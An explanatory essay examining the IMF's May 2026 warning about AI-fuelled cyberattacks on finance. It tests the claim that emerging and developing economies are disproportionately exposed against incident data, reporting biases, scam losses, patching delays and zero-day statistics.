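# Emerging-market exposure in the IMF's May 2026 warning on AI cyber threats to finance

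## What the IMF said about poorer countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has 191 member countries, monitors their economies, lends to governments in financial trouble, and trains and advises officials in central banks and finance ministries. On 7 May 2026 it warned in a blog post, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, that attackers equipped with artificial intelligence (AI) could destabilise the financial system. Two sentences near the end of this May warning dealt with poorer countries. The IMF wrote that these countries "may be disproportionately exposed" and asked for closer cooperation, more information sharing, and more training and technical assistance. Most of the reasoning came nearly eight weeks later, in an IMF staff note by five authors.

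### The countries in question

The IMF classes 43 of the economies in its database as advanced and the rest, 154 as of April 2026, as emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs). According to the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) to its World Economic Outlook, this division follows no strict criteria and has changed over the years. Bulgaria, for instance, moved into the advanced group in January 2026, when it adopted the euro.

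Emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs) are a varied group because they include every economy the IMF does not class as advanced. They have 86.1 per cent of the world's people and produce 60.1 per cent of its output, measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels. China alone accounts for 19.6 per cent of world output and India for 8.2 per cent, while the group's 58 low-income developing countries have a fifth of the world's population and produce 4.5 per cent of its output. The group includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as well as Somalia and Tuvalu. Three members of the European Union, Hungary, Poland and Romania, also belong to it.

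In its May warning, the IMF referred to "emerging and developing economies" without naming any. An argument based on scarce resources fits Somalia better than China or Qatar, so anyone testing the claim has to check which countries the evidence comes from.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and zero-days

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines most of the technical terms in its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023). A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and in the cases that matter here it is nearly always a software flaw. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Once someone has written the patch, every institution that uses the software has to install it. An institution's exposure window is the time until it does so, during which attackers can still use the flaw against it. A correlated failure occurs when many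 institutions fail at once because they share the same software or supplier.

People use "zero-day" in two ways. Strictly, it means a vulnerability that attackers exploit on or before the day it is publicly disclosed, and the IMF's staff relied on a measure of this kind in June. The Board defines it more loosely as any previously unknown vulnerability. AI companies tend to follow the looser usage when they announce how many zero-days a model has found, so their counts can run into the thousands even if attackers have exploited none of them.

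### The weeks before the warning

The warning was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model with exceptional skill at programming, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The company withheld it from the public and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* that the model's strength in cybersecurity came from its general ability to understand and modify complex software. In tests, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to; the oldest flaw it found was 27 years old. Within days, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about the model. On 12 April Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director,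 told CBS News that the world lacked the ability "to protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks", and added that "time is not our friend" (*Full transcript*, 2026). She said that the United States had addressed the issue at home but that it could easily arise elsewhere, so countries had to cooperate, a call she renewed in June. The IMF and the World Bank opened their Spring Meetings in Washington on 13 April, and fears about Anthropic's models dominated the conversations there, according to Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). The IMF issued its May warning less than four weeks after the meetings opened.

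### From cheaper flaws to a financial crisis

The May warning starts from the fact that banks, exchanges and payment systems run on much of the same software, rent computing power from the same cloud companies and send money and data over the same networks. The IMF wrote that advanced AI models can sharply cut the time and money needed to find a flaw in such systems and exploit it. Because a flaw in a widely used product exposes every bank that uses it, faster and cheaper discovery makes it more likely that attackers will hit many institutions at around the same time.

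Timing makes this worse, because attackers can use a vulnerability as soon as they find it, while defenders have to learn of it, wait for a patch or write one, test it, and install it without interrupting the bank's business. The IMF argued that AI models work so fast that vulnerabilities can be found and exploited before they are fixed, which gives attackers the advantage. It concluded from shared software and slow repair that cyber risk "is increasingly about correlated failures".

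If an attack disables several institutions together, the IMF expected payment disruptions, a loss of confidence, shortages of ready cash and fire sales (hurried sales of assets at depressed prices). Extreme losses could bring funding strains and raise doubts about solvency. The IMF's post does not explain how these problems lead to one another, but the links are familiar from ordinary banking crises. Depositors and lenders who cannot get at their money for several days may withdraw it as soon as they can. The bank then has to sell assets quickly, which lowers their price and causes losses at other institutions that hold them. A single bank in this position can usually borrow from other banks, but that is much harder if they were running the same software and may have been hit too.

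The IMF also called the risks systemic, because attacks grow more dangerous when the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses scale up quickly. It noted that finance shares its digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services, so an attack can spread between sectors. It warned that reliance on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models increases the damage from any one exploited weakness.

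None of this had yet happened on the scale the IMF feared. The IMF's April 2024 analysis, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024), described cyber incidents as "thus far" not systemic but named AI among the developments that could change this. The May warning repeated this concern and added a concrete example of what a model could do. Its argument about what could follow for the financial system rests more on reasoning and the 2024 analysis than on any attack that AI had made possible.

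The IMF also noted that in May 2026 few people had access to the most capable models, and that closed software written for the financial industry was harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It expected both protections to weaken quickly as capabilities spread and leaks occurred. Defenders could also use AI to spot intruders or to remove flaws before a product goes on sale, but only if they invested in integrating and overseeing the tools. For the breaches that would happen anyway, the IMF recommended controls that stop an intruder from moving further through a network, which it admitted are "often costly and complex". It did not connect this point to poorer countries, though a small bank with a small budget will find the recommended defences hardest to afford.

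### The two sentences

In its section on international cooperation, the IMF said that inconsistent oversight could weaken an interconnected system. It then wrote that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses" because they "often have more severe resource constraints". The IMF gave this exposure as the reason for its three requests.

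"May be" expresses a possibility without indicating how likely it is. The IMF used firmer language elsewhere in the same post, writing that attackers "have the advantage over defenders" and that defences "will inevitably be breached". Its weaker wording about poorer countries therefore looks deliberate, and a fair summary has to keep it.

The post doesn't say what "disproportionately" is measured against. It could mean that EMDEs suffer more attacks than their share of the world's banking would suggest, that a given kind of attack succeeds more often there, or that the same loss hurts more in a small economy than in a large one. Each of these could be shown without the others, and each would require different data. "Exposed" is just as imprecise because it describes a condition, and a country can be highly exposed for years before anyone attacks it.

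The phrase about resource constraints is the most plausible part of the statement and also the vaguest. It could refer to money, skilled staff, modern equipment or the budgets of supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and payment systems. The word "often" is appropriate because not every country in the group faces the constraint.

The IMF also referred to attackers "targeting regions with weaker defenses", which assumes that criminals and hostile states seek out weak targets. The rest of the post describes a different mechanism, in which a flaw in common software endangers banks in Frankfurt and Nairobi alike, without anyone choosing a region. Under that mechanism, poorer countries would do worse only if they repaired the flaw later or recovered from the attack more slowly. Both mechanisms could operate together, but evidence that shared software creates risk does not show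 that attackers target weaker regions, and the IMF supplied no evidence that they do.

The post gives no figures or sources for any part of its claim about emerging and developing economies. It mentions no attack on a bank in such a country and does not compare countries' defences. By writing "That's why", the IMF bases its requests on a possibility it had asserted but not yet supported.

The IMF's three requests do not depend entirely on poorer countries being more exposed. Coordination and information sharing would help against correlated failures even if every country were equally exposed, and the stated purpose of all three requests is to preserve global financial stability, which concerns rich countries as much as poor ones. But the case for expanding capacity development is much stronger if some countries' authorities really do lag behind. Capacity development is the IMF's name for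 the technical assistance and training it provides to those authorities, so the IMF was recommending more of a service that it supplies itself. In a summary of its 2024 work on cyber risk, it said it was already helping members through capacity building and assessments of their financial sectors.

### How the wording hardened in the press

The news agency AFP reported the warning at once, and newspapers in two EMDEs carried its story. The Star in Malaysia ran it as *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system*, and Dawn in Pakistan ran it as *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026). Both papers quoted the IMF's clause on emerging and developing countries with its "may" intact. Their headlines called the threats themselves inevitable, whereas the IMF had said that attackers would inevitably breach some defences, as an argument for containment and fast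 recovery. The story also called the IMF's blog post "a new report" and described its writers as a study's authors.

Banking Exchange, a trade publication, changed the substance of the IMF's claim. Its article *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Raise Fresh Risks for Financial Stability, IMF Warns* said that "the biggest risks" fall on emerging markets, whose defences "may not yet be up to the level required". The IMF had largely assumed that defences were weaker in these countries and said only that their exposure might be greater. Banking Exchange presented the greater exposure as fact and hedged the claim about defences instead. It also turned a comparison between groups of countries into a ranking of all the risks in the warning, which the IMF never attempted.

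Other details in the Banking Exchange article suggest that its staff used sources besides the post. The article attributes to the IMF concerns about deepfakes and synthetic identities, which the May warning doesn't mention. It also puts quotation marks around a sentence on platforms and cloud providers that is closer to AFP's paraphrase than to the IMF's own bullet point. Readers who see the claim in this form will think the IMF had measured something.

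### The June Note

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (IMF Note 2026/005, the June Note), by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, was published on 30 June 2026 and covers the subject more fully than the May warning. Its first author, Tobias Adrian, is the IMF's Financial Counsellor, a senior official. The paper presents only the views of its five authors, which, according to its disclaimer, do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board, through which member governments direct the institution. The IMF attaches a similar disclaimer to everything on its blog, including the May warning. "The IMF warned" is therefore shorthand in both cases, as the member countries did not vote on either text.

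Adrian and colleagues listed the position of EMDEs as one of five structural vulnerabilities in the financial system, calling it a widening "global security divide". They said EMDEs depend on the same global digital infrastructure as advanced economies but often have fewer defensive resources, weaker supervisory capacity and less access to the newest defensive AI. They added that EMDEs may install patches late, rely more on outside service providers and on small vendors whose bespoke software (built for one institution or a small market) takes longer to patch, and have more single points of failure.

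This case is more specific than the one in May, and a researcher could check each part of it. It is still hedged, since the divide "could leave" EMDEs disproportionately exposed, and it still generalizes about EMDEs as a group. The paper describes the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, as one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind in the world. Hungary, Poland and Romania are subject to it, so their classification as EMDEs is little guide to how strict their rules are.

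One of the reasons also seems to conflict with the May warning, in which the IMF counted closed, industry-specific software as a protection because attackers find it harder to work on. Adrian and colleagues accept that AI is less effective against bespoke systems and list this among the mitigating factors, but they also name the same software as a source of danger because its vendors are slow to repair it. Both can be true, since software that is harder to attack can still stay vulnerable for longer once attackers find a flaw. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the June Note does not settle.

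The passages on EMDEs also cite no study and give no figure. The statistics elsewhere in the paper describe attackers in general. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's report that activity by AI-enabled adversaries rose by 89 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and that intruders needed an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. They add that zero-days, in the strict sense, have become much more common. These figures support the view that defenders everywhere have less time, but showing that defenders in Lagos or Dhaka have less time than those in London would require data broken down by country.

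In June, Adrian and colleagues did not repeat the earlier suggestion that attackers seek out regions with weaker defences, and none of their reasons depends on it.

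## Do attackers choose countries with weaker defences?

The May warning's idea that attackers go after "regions with weaker defenses" makes some sense. Attackers have good reason to prefer a poorly defended bank to a well-defended one, unless the well-defended bank holds far more money.

Weak defences make an attack more likely to succeed, but they attract more attacks only if attackers notice the weakness and think it worth exploiting. Most published figures measure only one of attempted attacks, successful attacks or the resulting harm, so it helps to check which.

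### What an attack is worth

For a criminal who wants money, the value of attacking a particular bank is:

expected gain = (chance of success × sum obtainable) − cost of the attack

The cost of an attack covers tools, labour, the launderer's share of the proceeds, and some allowance for the risk of arrest. Weak defences raise the chance of success and usually also lower the cost, because the intruder spends less time getting in.

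Suppose a successful attack on a rich, well-defended bank yields $10 million, but only one attack in a hundred succeeds. A successful attack on a poorer, weakly defended bank yields $200,000, and one attack in five succeeds. These figures are invented.

| Invented example | Rich, well-defended bank | Poorer, weakly defended bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sum obtainable | $10,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 20% |
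| Average takings per attempt | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of an attack without AI | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected gain without AI | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Cost after a tenfold fall | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected gain after the fall | $92,000 | $35,000 |

Without AI, a calculating criminal does not attack the poorer bank. Its defences fail twenty times as often as the rich bank's, but it is too small for an attack to be profitable. Once costs fall tenfold, the same attack makes $35,000 on average, and a fall of just over a fifth would be enough to make it profitable. The rich bank is still a much better target.

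Cheaper attacks can therefore cause a steep rise in attacks on small banks in poor countries, even if those banks are no attacker's first choice. Attackers prefer a weakly defended bank only when the better odds of success outweigh the smaller amount of money it holds. In the example, an attack on the poorer bank is twenty times as likely to succeed, but the bank holds a fiftieth as much. If it held $1 million, average takings would be $200,000 and it would be the more attractive target. By this reasoning, the likeliest targets are large institutions with poor defences. The central bank of a poor country is an obvious candidate because it may hold substantial reserves.

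The ranking matters less if the attacker doesn't have to choose. A gang with five skilled members has to decide where to spend its time, but one with software that can attack hundreds of banks at once can try every bank it expects to profit from. Adrian and colleagues wrote that AI reduces the expertise, time and coordination needed for sophisticated attacks, so more people can carry them out. They added that AI can find flaws in old or specialised code written in programming languages that few human attackers know. Both changes widen the range of targets even if attackers have no preference for poor countries.

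AI might also draw attackers back towards rich banks. It may improve an attack's chance of success as well as lowering its cost, and a better chance is worth more where there is more to steal. Raising the chance from 1 to 2 per cent at the rich bank adds $100,000 to the average takings, as much as raising it from 20 to 70 per cent at the poorer bank. Some costs may also hardly fall, because somebody still has to get the stolen money out of the banking system without being caught.

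The formula also leaves out attackers who are not after money. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The agency believed that about three quarters of them had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Hostile states pick targets for strategic reasons, so they may ignore a badly defended bank in a country that doesn't interest them. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

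### Ten years of recorded attacks

Six weeks before its May warning, the IMF published data on the subject in Working Paper 26/62, *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector* (Khiaonarong and Zheng, 2026). The paper covers attacks between 2014 and 2023 from the Cyber Events Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile by searching the web for public reports and coding each one by date, type of attack and industry. They include an event only if someone's unauthorised effort had the intended effect on its target. The database therefore leaves out attacks that banks repelled and successful attacks that they kept quiet.

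Khiaonarong and Zheng counted 14,055 events in 162 jurisdictions and 20 industries. They treated an attack with two different effects as two events and left out events of undefined type. Finance accounted for 1,246 events, or 9 per cent, and its share rose from 6 per cent in 2014 to 13 per cent in 2023. A 2024 IMF study, which covered a longer period, put finance's share at almost a fifth, which gives some idea of how much these counts depend on who compiles them.

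The United States recorded 6,479 events, far more than any other country, and Khiaonarong and Zheng found that EMDEs reported significantly fewer. They present the US figure as a count of attacks on finance, but it is five times the world total for finance, so it must cover all industries. On that reading, the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people, accounts for 46 per cent of the events in the database. At face value, this is the opposite of what the May warning suggested, because most of the known successful attacks were in rich, highly digital economies with a great deal to steal.

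Khiaonarong and Zheng's count of events at central banks doesn't support their conclusion that those in EMDEs are "significantly more likely to be targets". Of the 38 events, 22 took place in emerging markets and 16 in developed ones, but EMDEs have many more central banks to attack. They make up 154 of the 197 economies in the IMF's database, or 78 per cent, but had only 58 per cent of the events. Some of these countries share a central bank, but EMDEs would need to have fewer than about 60 central banks for 22 events to exceed their proportional share, and they have well over a hundred.

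Eighteen of the 38 events also date from a single year, 2016. Throughout May of that year, the activist group Anonymous knocked central banks' websites offline in Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia, in protest at what it saw as economic injustice. Khiaonarong and Zheng suggested this campaign as an explanation for that year's total, along with the possible effect of new malware. The protesters were not choosing targets for profit, so their choices are weak evidence of where thieves would attack.

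The same difficulty affects the comparison between large and small banks. Regulators class about thirty banks as globally systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one of them could damage the world's financial system. These banks suffered only 13 per cent of the recorded events in banking, and Khiaonarong and Zheng suggested that smaller banks may be more frequent targets because they invest less in security. But 13 per cent is roughly 75 events, or more than two per bank over the decade, while the other 500 or so events were spread over many thousands of smaller lenders. Each of the large banks was therefore far more likely to appear in the database than a typical small bank. Large banks may find it harder to keep an attack out of the news, but the same pattern would also arise if attackers chose targets by expected gain.

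Khiaonarong and Zheng argued that weak legal frameworks and a shortage of experts may attract criminals to EMDEs, which they see as "low-risk, high-reward environments". This argument adds the risk of arrest to the idea in the May warning. Khiaonarong and Zheng cited no evidence of what criminals perceive, such as interviews, court records or messages between gang members, so it remains a hypothesis about motives.

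### Attacks that go unreported

The database contains only attacks that somebody has made public, so none of this shows that attackers spare poorer countries. Khiaonarong and Zheng warned that it may miss attacks reported only in local languages. They noted that central banks may keep quiet for fear of losing public confidence, and that very few countries legally require them to disclose an attack. They added that advanced economies have stronger reporting mechanisms.

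The distortion could be large. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 successful attacks, and 60 become public in the first but only 10 in the second. Public reports would show six times as many attacks in the first country, though the true numbers are equal. Nobody knows the real proportions, and much goes unreported in rich countries too. Canada's national anti-fraud centre estimated that people report only 5 to 10 per cent of fraud and cybercrime, and in an industry survey in Singapore, 68 per cent of scam victims had not gone to the police. Low counts in EMDEs are therefore poor evidence of safety, but they are also poor evidence of a hidden wave of attacks, which would need separate support.

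Reporting also changes over time. A new legal duty to report or a well-publicised scandal can raise the count even when attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. Khiaonarong and Zheng acknowledge that part of the jump among insurers after 2020 may be cases that firms would not previously have disclosed.

More recent national figures don't solve the problem, because each authority counts something different. Kenya's Communications Authority logged 7.9 billion "cyber threats" in the first eight months of 2025, according to *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats* (Ngugi, 2026). The 200 or so incidents counted by Britain's NCSC were cases serious enough for the agency to manage, so the two figures can't show which country is attacked more. Comparing income groups would require authorities in rich and poor countries to apply the same definition and the same duty to report.

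### Scams and national income

Khiaonarong and Zheng also looked at online fraud, in which criminals deceive a bank's customers and may never touch its systems. They found that recorded cases nearly tripled in ten years, to about 2.5 million in 2022, based on figures that 60 jurisdictions reported, mostly to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Only 13 countries reported enough data to show a trend over the decade, and reporting was especially sparse in Africa and the Middle East. Across 38 countries, recorded cases per 100,000 people tended to rise with income per head. Again, people in richer countries may suffer more fraud, or may have better ways to report it.

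Losses look different when set against the size of the economy. Industry studies by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance put worldwide losses at around $1 trillion in 2024. For some developing countries the estimates ranged from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), a larger share than in developed countries, although individual victims in developed countries lost more money. The two findings are compatible. If scams cost the average resident $500 in a country where GDP per head is $60,000, the loss is 0.8 per cent of GDP. An average loss of $100 in a country where GDP per head is $3,000 comes to 3.3 per cent. (These figures are invented too.)

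This is some of the better evidence for a version of the IMF's claim, that a given amount of crime hurts more where people have less. The estimates are rough, however. The alliance's total cost of $688 billion for Asia comes from a survey of 24,731 people in 13 places, an average of fewer than 2,000 in each. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded American losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, or about 0.06 per cent of GDP, but that figure counts only what victims reported to the centre. Comparing it with a survey estimate of 4.2 per cent for a developing country would greatly exaggerate the gap.

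Scam losses also do not necessarily harm banks. Britain requires payment firms to reimburse many of the customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, so a bank can bear the loss. Where no such rule exists, the customer may bear all of it. A country can lose several per cent of its GDP to scams while its banks stay solvent, though customers who lose trust in digital payments may eventually stop using them.

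### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The Maryland data stop in 2023, before AI could do much of an attacker's work. By autumn 2026 it could, and the clearest reports of its use in attacks came from rich countries. On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post on attacks by AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers were using software that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap, capable AI models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

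The NCSC found the fall in costs that the invented example assumes, along with changes in the speed, scale and persistence of attacks. The attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked before. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, noted that some successful attacks caused downtime while others gave attackers a foothold inside a network for later use. Without a count of attempts and successes, it is impossible to tell whether the success rate rose or attackers merely tried more often.

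The agency's position had seemed different three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported Horne's warning alongside an admission that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in vulnerabilities that software makers were finding. The two statements may refer to different flaws. Attackers could have been using AI to exploit old, neglected flaws more often while leaving the newly discovered ones largely untouched.

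Japanese businesses reported 830 incidents of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. The figures come from Japan's privacy regulator and exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so they don't cover banks, although Sony Life Insurance was among the companies that announced a possible leak. *Puluhan Juta Data Pelanggan Bocor di Jepang, AI Disorot* (Jumali, 2026), an Indonesian report on the attacks in Japan and South Korea, includes banks among the organisations under threat.

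It is less certain how much of the Japanese surge was due to AI. The Nippon.com article *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's totals, as Xinhua reported them, don't count those attacks separately. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* says that overseas hackers once found Japanese companies difficult targets because of the language, and that AI has removed that barrier. This could explain the surge, since Japan has many valuable targets and attacking them became profitable once it took less effort. The language barrier may now also be failing to protect banks in EMDEs such as Thailand and Ethiopia, which work in languages that few foreign criminals read. Banks that do business in English, as many in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines do, had less of this protection to lose.

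Attackers could also find weak defences in rich countries. News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* quotes the hacking group Qilin calling Japan "one of the countries with the weakest computer security in the world". The remark is not a measurement, and criminals have reasons to humiliate their victims. But Britain's NCSC made a similar complaint about its own country. Its news release *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses.

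The autumn attacks suggest that the May warning was wrong to treat attackers as choosing between countries. Faisal described automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in many organisations' internet-facing systems "in quick succession". An attacker who works this way is looking for neglected servers and may not care which country they are in. EMDEs would still suffer disproportionately if they had more neglected servers, which depends on how quickly their institutions install patches. The reports from Britain and Japan do not show whether that happened, because both countries have agencies that collect and publicise incident reports. A similar surge in a country without such an agency could have gone largely unnoticed abroad.

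### Losses at Kenyan banks

Kenya is one EMDE whose data distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones and from losses. Its Communications Authority logged 7.9 billion threats in eight months of 2025, double the total for all of 2024, but a "threat" can be a single automated probe that achieves nothing. Ngugi also reported the central bank's figures, which are a better measure of harm. Cases of cyber fraud in the banking sector rose from 153 to 353 in 2024, and losses nearly quadrupled to 1.5 billion shillings, or about $12 million.

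Kenyan banks reported more successful frauds, and the average loss per case rose by something like 70 per cent, to about 4.2 million shillings ($33,000). That is a serious deterioration in one year, though the sums are small for a banking system and nowhere near large enough to threaten its stability. Kenya is a leader in mobile money, so criminals may have more ways into its banks than into those of countries with similar incomes. The Africa Cyber Immersion Centre estimated that the whole country lost 29.9 billion shillings to hackers and cyber incidents in 2024/25.

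The central bank's figures predate Claude Mythos Preview by more than a year, and Ngugi did not attribute any of the cases to AI. The article describes criminals' use of AI to automate intrusions and imitate voices as a general trend, but it names no bank that lost money this way. No such bank appears in the May warning or the June Note either. The claim that AI has already made these institutions a favoured target therefore lacks a documented example in the sources where one would expect to find it.

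That silence is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A bank that discovers a theft often cannot tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the code used to steal the money. The company that runs the model may be able to tell, and Anthropic has published reports on the misuse of its own systems. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and that the more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open-source models to avoid its monitoring. The cheap open models that the NCSC described in November can run on an attacker's own computer, where no AI company can monitor their use.

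## Late patches in shared and locally built software

Automated attacks do the most damage to institutions that leave known flaws unpatched the longest. Adrian and colleagues gave two reasons why banks in EMDEs may do so, one involving software used worldwide and the other involving software from small local suppliers.

When the maker of a shared product, such as an operating system, releases a patch, every customer can get it the same day. But Adrian and colleagues warned that banks in EMDEs may install it later than others because they are short of capacity and neglect some "cyber hygiene", meaning routine upkeep such as tracking which machines run which programs. A bank has to find every copy of the affected software before it can test and install the patch, and a single technician with other duties will need longer for this than a large team.

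The delay starts earlier with bespoke software, because the vendor has to write the patch before any bank can install it. A large software company has people on call for this, but a vendor with a dozen programmers and thirty client banks may have to take programmers off other work. If each bank runs a slightly different version, the vendor also has to repeat part of the job for each one. Hiring more technicians at the bank would not get the patch written sooner.

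Cloud services are partly an exception. The provider patches its own services for all customers together, so a bank in Nairobi gets the fix as early as one in Frankfurt. The lag affects only software that a bank has to update itself, including whatever it installs on rented machines. An EMDE bank that moves more of its work to the cloud may narrow the gap, but it will also depend more on the provider.

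Adrian and colleagues gave no patching times for either shared or locally built software, so showing how much a delay would matter requires an invented example.

### Thirty days against 120

Suppose that bank A installs each patch 30 days after its release and bank B after 120 days. Attackers exploit some flaws at once, on the day the patch comes out, and reach the others only after both banks have patched. A bank's average exposure is then:

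average exposure = share of flaws exploited at once × days the bank takes to patch

The average covers only flaws that attackers eventually exploit. If they exploit 30 per cent of these immediately, bank A is exposed for 9 days on average and bank B for 36. If the share rises to 70 per cent, the averages rise to 21 and 84 days. The shares roughly match figures the IMF published in October 2026, but the patching times are made up.

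| When attackers exploit the flaws | Bank A (30 days) | Bank B (120 days) | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% at once, the rest after both have patched | 9 days | 36 days | 27 days | 4.0 |
| 70% at once, the rest after both have patched | 21 days | 84 days | 63 days | 4.0 |
| 30% at once, the rest on day 60 | 9 days | 78 days | 69 days | 8.7 |
| 70% at once, the rest on day 60 | 21 days | 102 days | 81 days | 4.9 |

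In the first two rows, faster exploitation adds 12 days to bank A's average exposure and 48 to bank B's, although neither bank has changed its habits. Bank B is still four times as exposed as bank A, but if every day of exposure carries the same risk of a break-in, it can expect four times as many additional break-ins.

The constant ratio depends on the assumption that the slower attackers always arrive too late. In the last two rows, they instead arrive on day 60, when bank A has patched and bank B hasn't. Bank B is then nearly nine times as exposed at first, because bank A escapes all the later attacks. As attackers speed up, bank A loses much of the benefit of patching promptly and the ratio falls to just under five, but the gap still grows from 69 to 81 days. Faster attacks can therefore increase the slow bank's exposure while lowering its ratio to the prompt bank's, which is a problem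 for a claim that relies on the word "disproportionately".

Both banks are equally exposed until a patch exists, however quickly they install it. If attackers start 20 days before the release, each bank has 20 more days of exposure for each flaw exploited early. If 70 per cent of the flaws are exploited early, the average exposures become 35 and 98 days. The gap is still 63 days, but the ratio drops to 2.8. The longer attackers are ahead of the patch, the more a bank's safety depends on noticing intruders and limiting what they can reach. EMDE banks may be worse at that too, but not because they patch late.

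### Where the 70 per cent comes from

In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post on the IMF's blog, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) wrote that software providers had "almost no time" to patch before attackers struck in more than 70 per cent of the cases reported so far in 2026. They put the share at less than half that in 2021, when providers "typically" had nearly 300 days.

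These figures appear to come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Adrian and colleagues cited in June for a chart of the same two measures. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. The site starts from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists flaws that have a CVE number, the standard public identifier. It keeps those that attackers are known to have exploited, according to lists from a US government agency and the company VulnCheck. For each, it counts the days from the database's publication date to the first recorded exploitation. If the result is zero or less, the flaw is a zero-day in the strict sense. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives these results as of May 2026:

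| Year of CVE number | Zero-day share | Median days to exploitation | Mean days (extremes removed) | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19% | 771 | 830 | 273 |
| 2021 | 31% | 68 | 304 | 486 |
| 2023 | 42% | 5.3 | 127 | 505 |
| 2024 | 48% | 0.5 | 53 | 620 |
| 2025 | 54% | 0.0 | 21 | 483 |
| 2026 | 68% | 0.0 | 2.4 | 44 |

The "reported cases" are only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5 per cent of all published flaws. Seventy per cent of that is roughly 1 per cent of published flaws. Nobody has recorded an attack on the great majority of flaws, so a bank that applies the IMF's sentence to all its software will wrongly conclude that patching is hopeless.

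"Typically" is also a poor description of the 300-day figure, which is close to the mean for 2021. A minority of very late attacks pulled that mean up. The median was 68 days, so attackers exploited half of that year's flaws within about ten weeks of publication. Even in 2021, Bank B's 120 days would have been too late for most of them.

The site also does not measure how much time software providers had to fix a flaw. Its count begins when the flaw becomes public, but the people who find flaws often tell the provider privately and wait for a patch before publishing. A provider could work on a patch for three months and still appear in the data as having had no time if the first attack came on the day the patch was released.

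The 2026 figures are also skewed because slow attacks on that year's flaws haven't happened yet. For example, attackers might eventually exploit 100 flaws published on 1 January, 40 of them on the first day and the other 60 at an even pace over the next 600 days. A count after 120 days would include the 40 early cases and only 12 of the others, giving a zero-day share of 77 per cent when the true share is 40 per cent. The 2021 count includes five years of late attacks, while the 2026 count covered only four months in May and about nine by October. Part of the difference between those years therefore comes from the shorter period over which the 2026 attacks were counted.

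The May figure was also based on only 44 flaws. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, wide enough to include the 54 per cent recorded for 2025.

Early figures may err in the other direction. The US agency's list of exploited flaws began only in November 2021, and the site uses the date a flaw joined the list to estimate when exploitation began. A flaw that attackers used in January 2021 could therefore be recorded as exploited about 300 days late. The site draws on another VulnCheck database to find earlier dates, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

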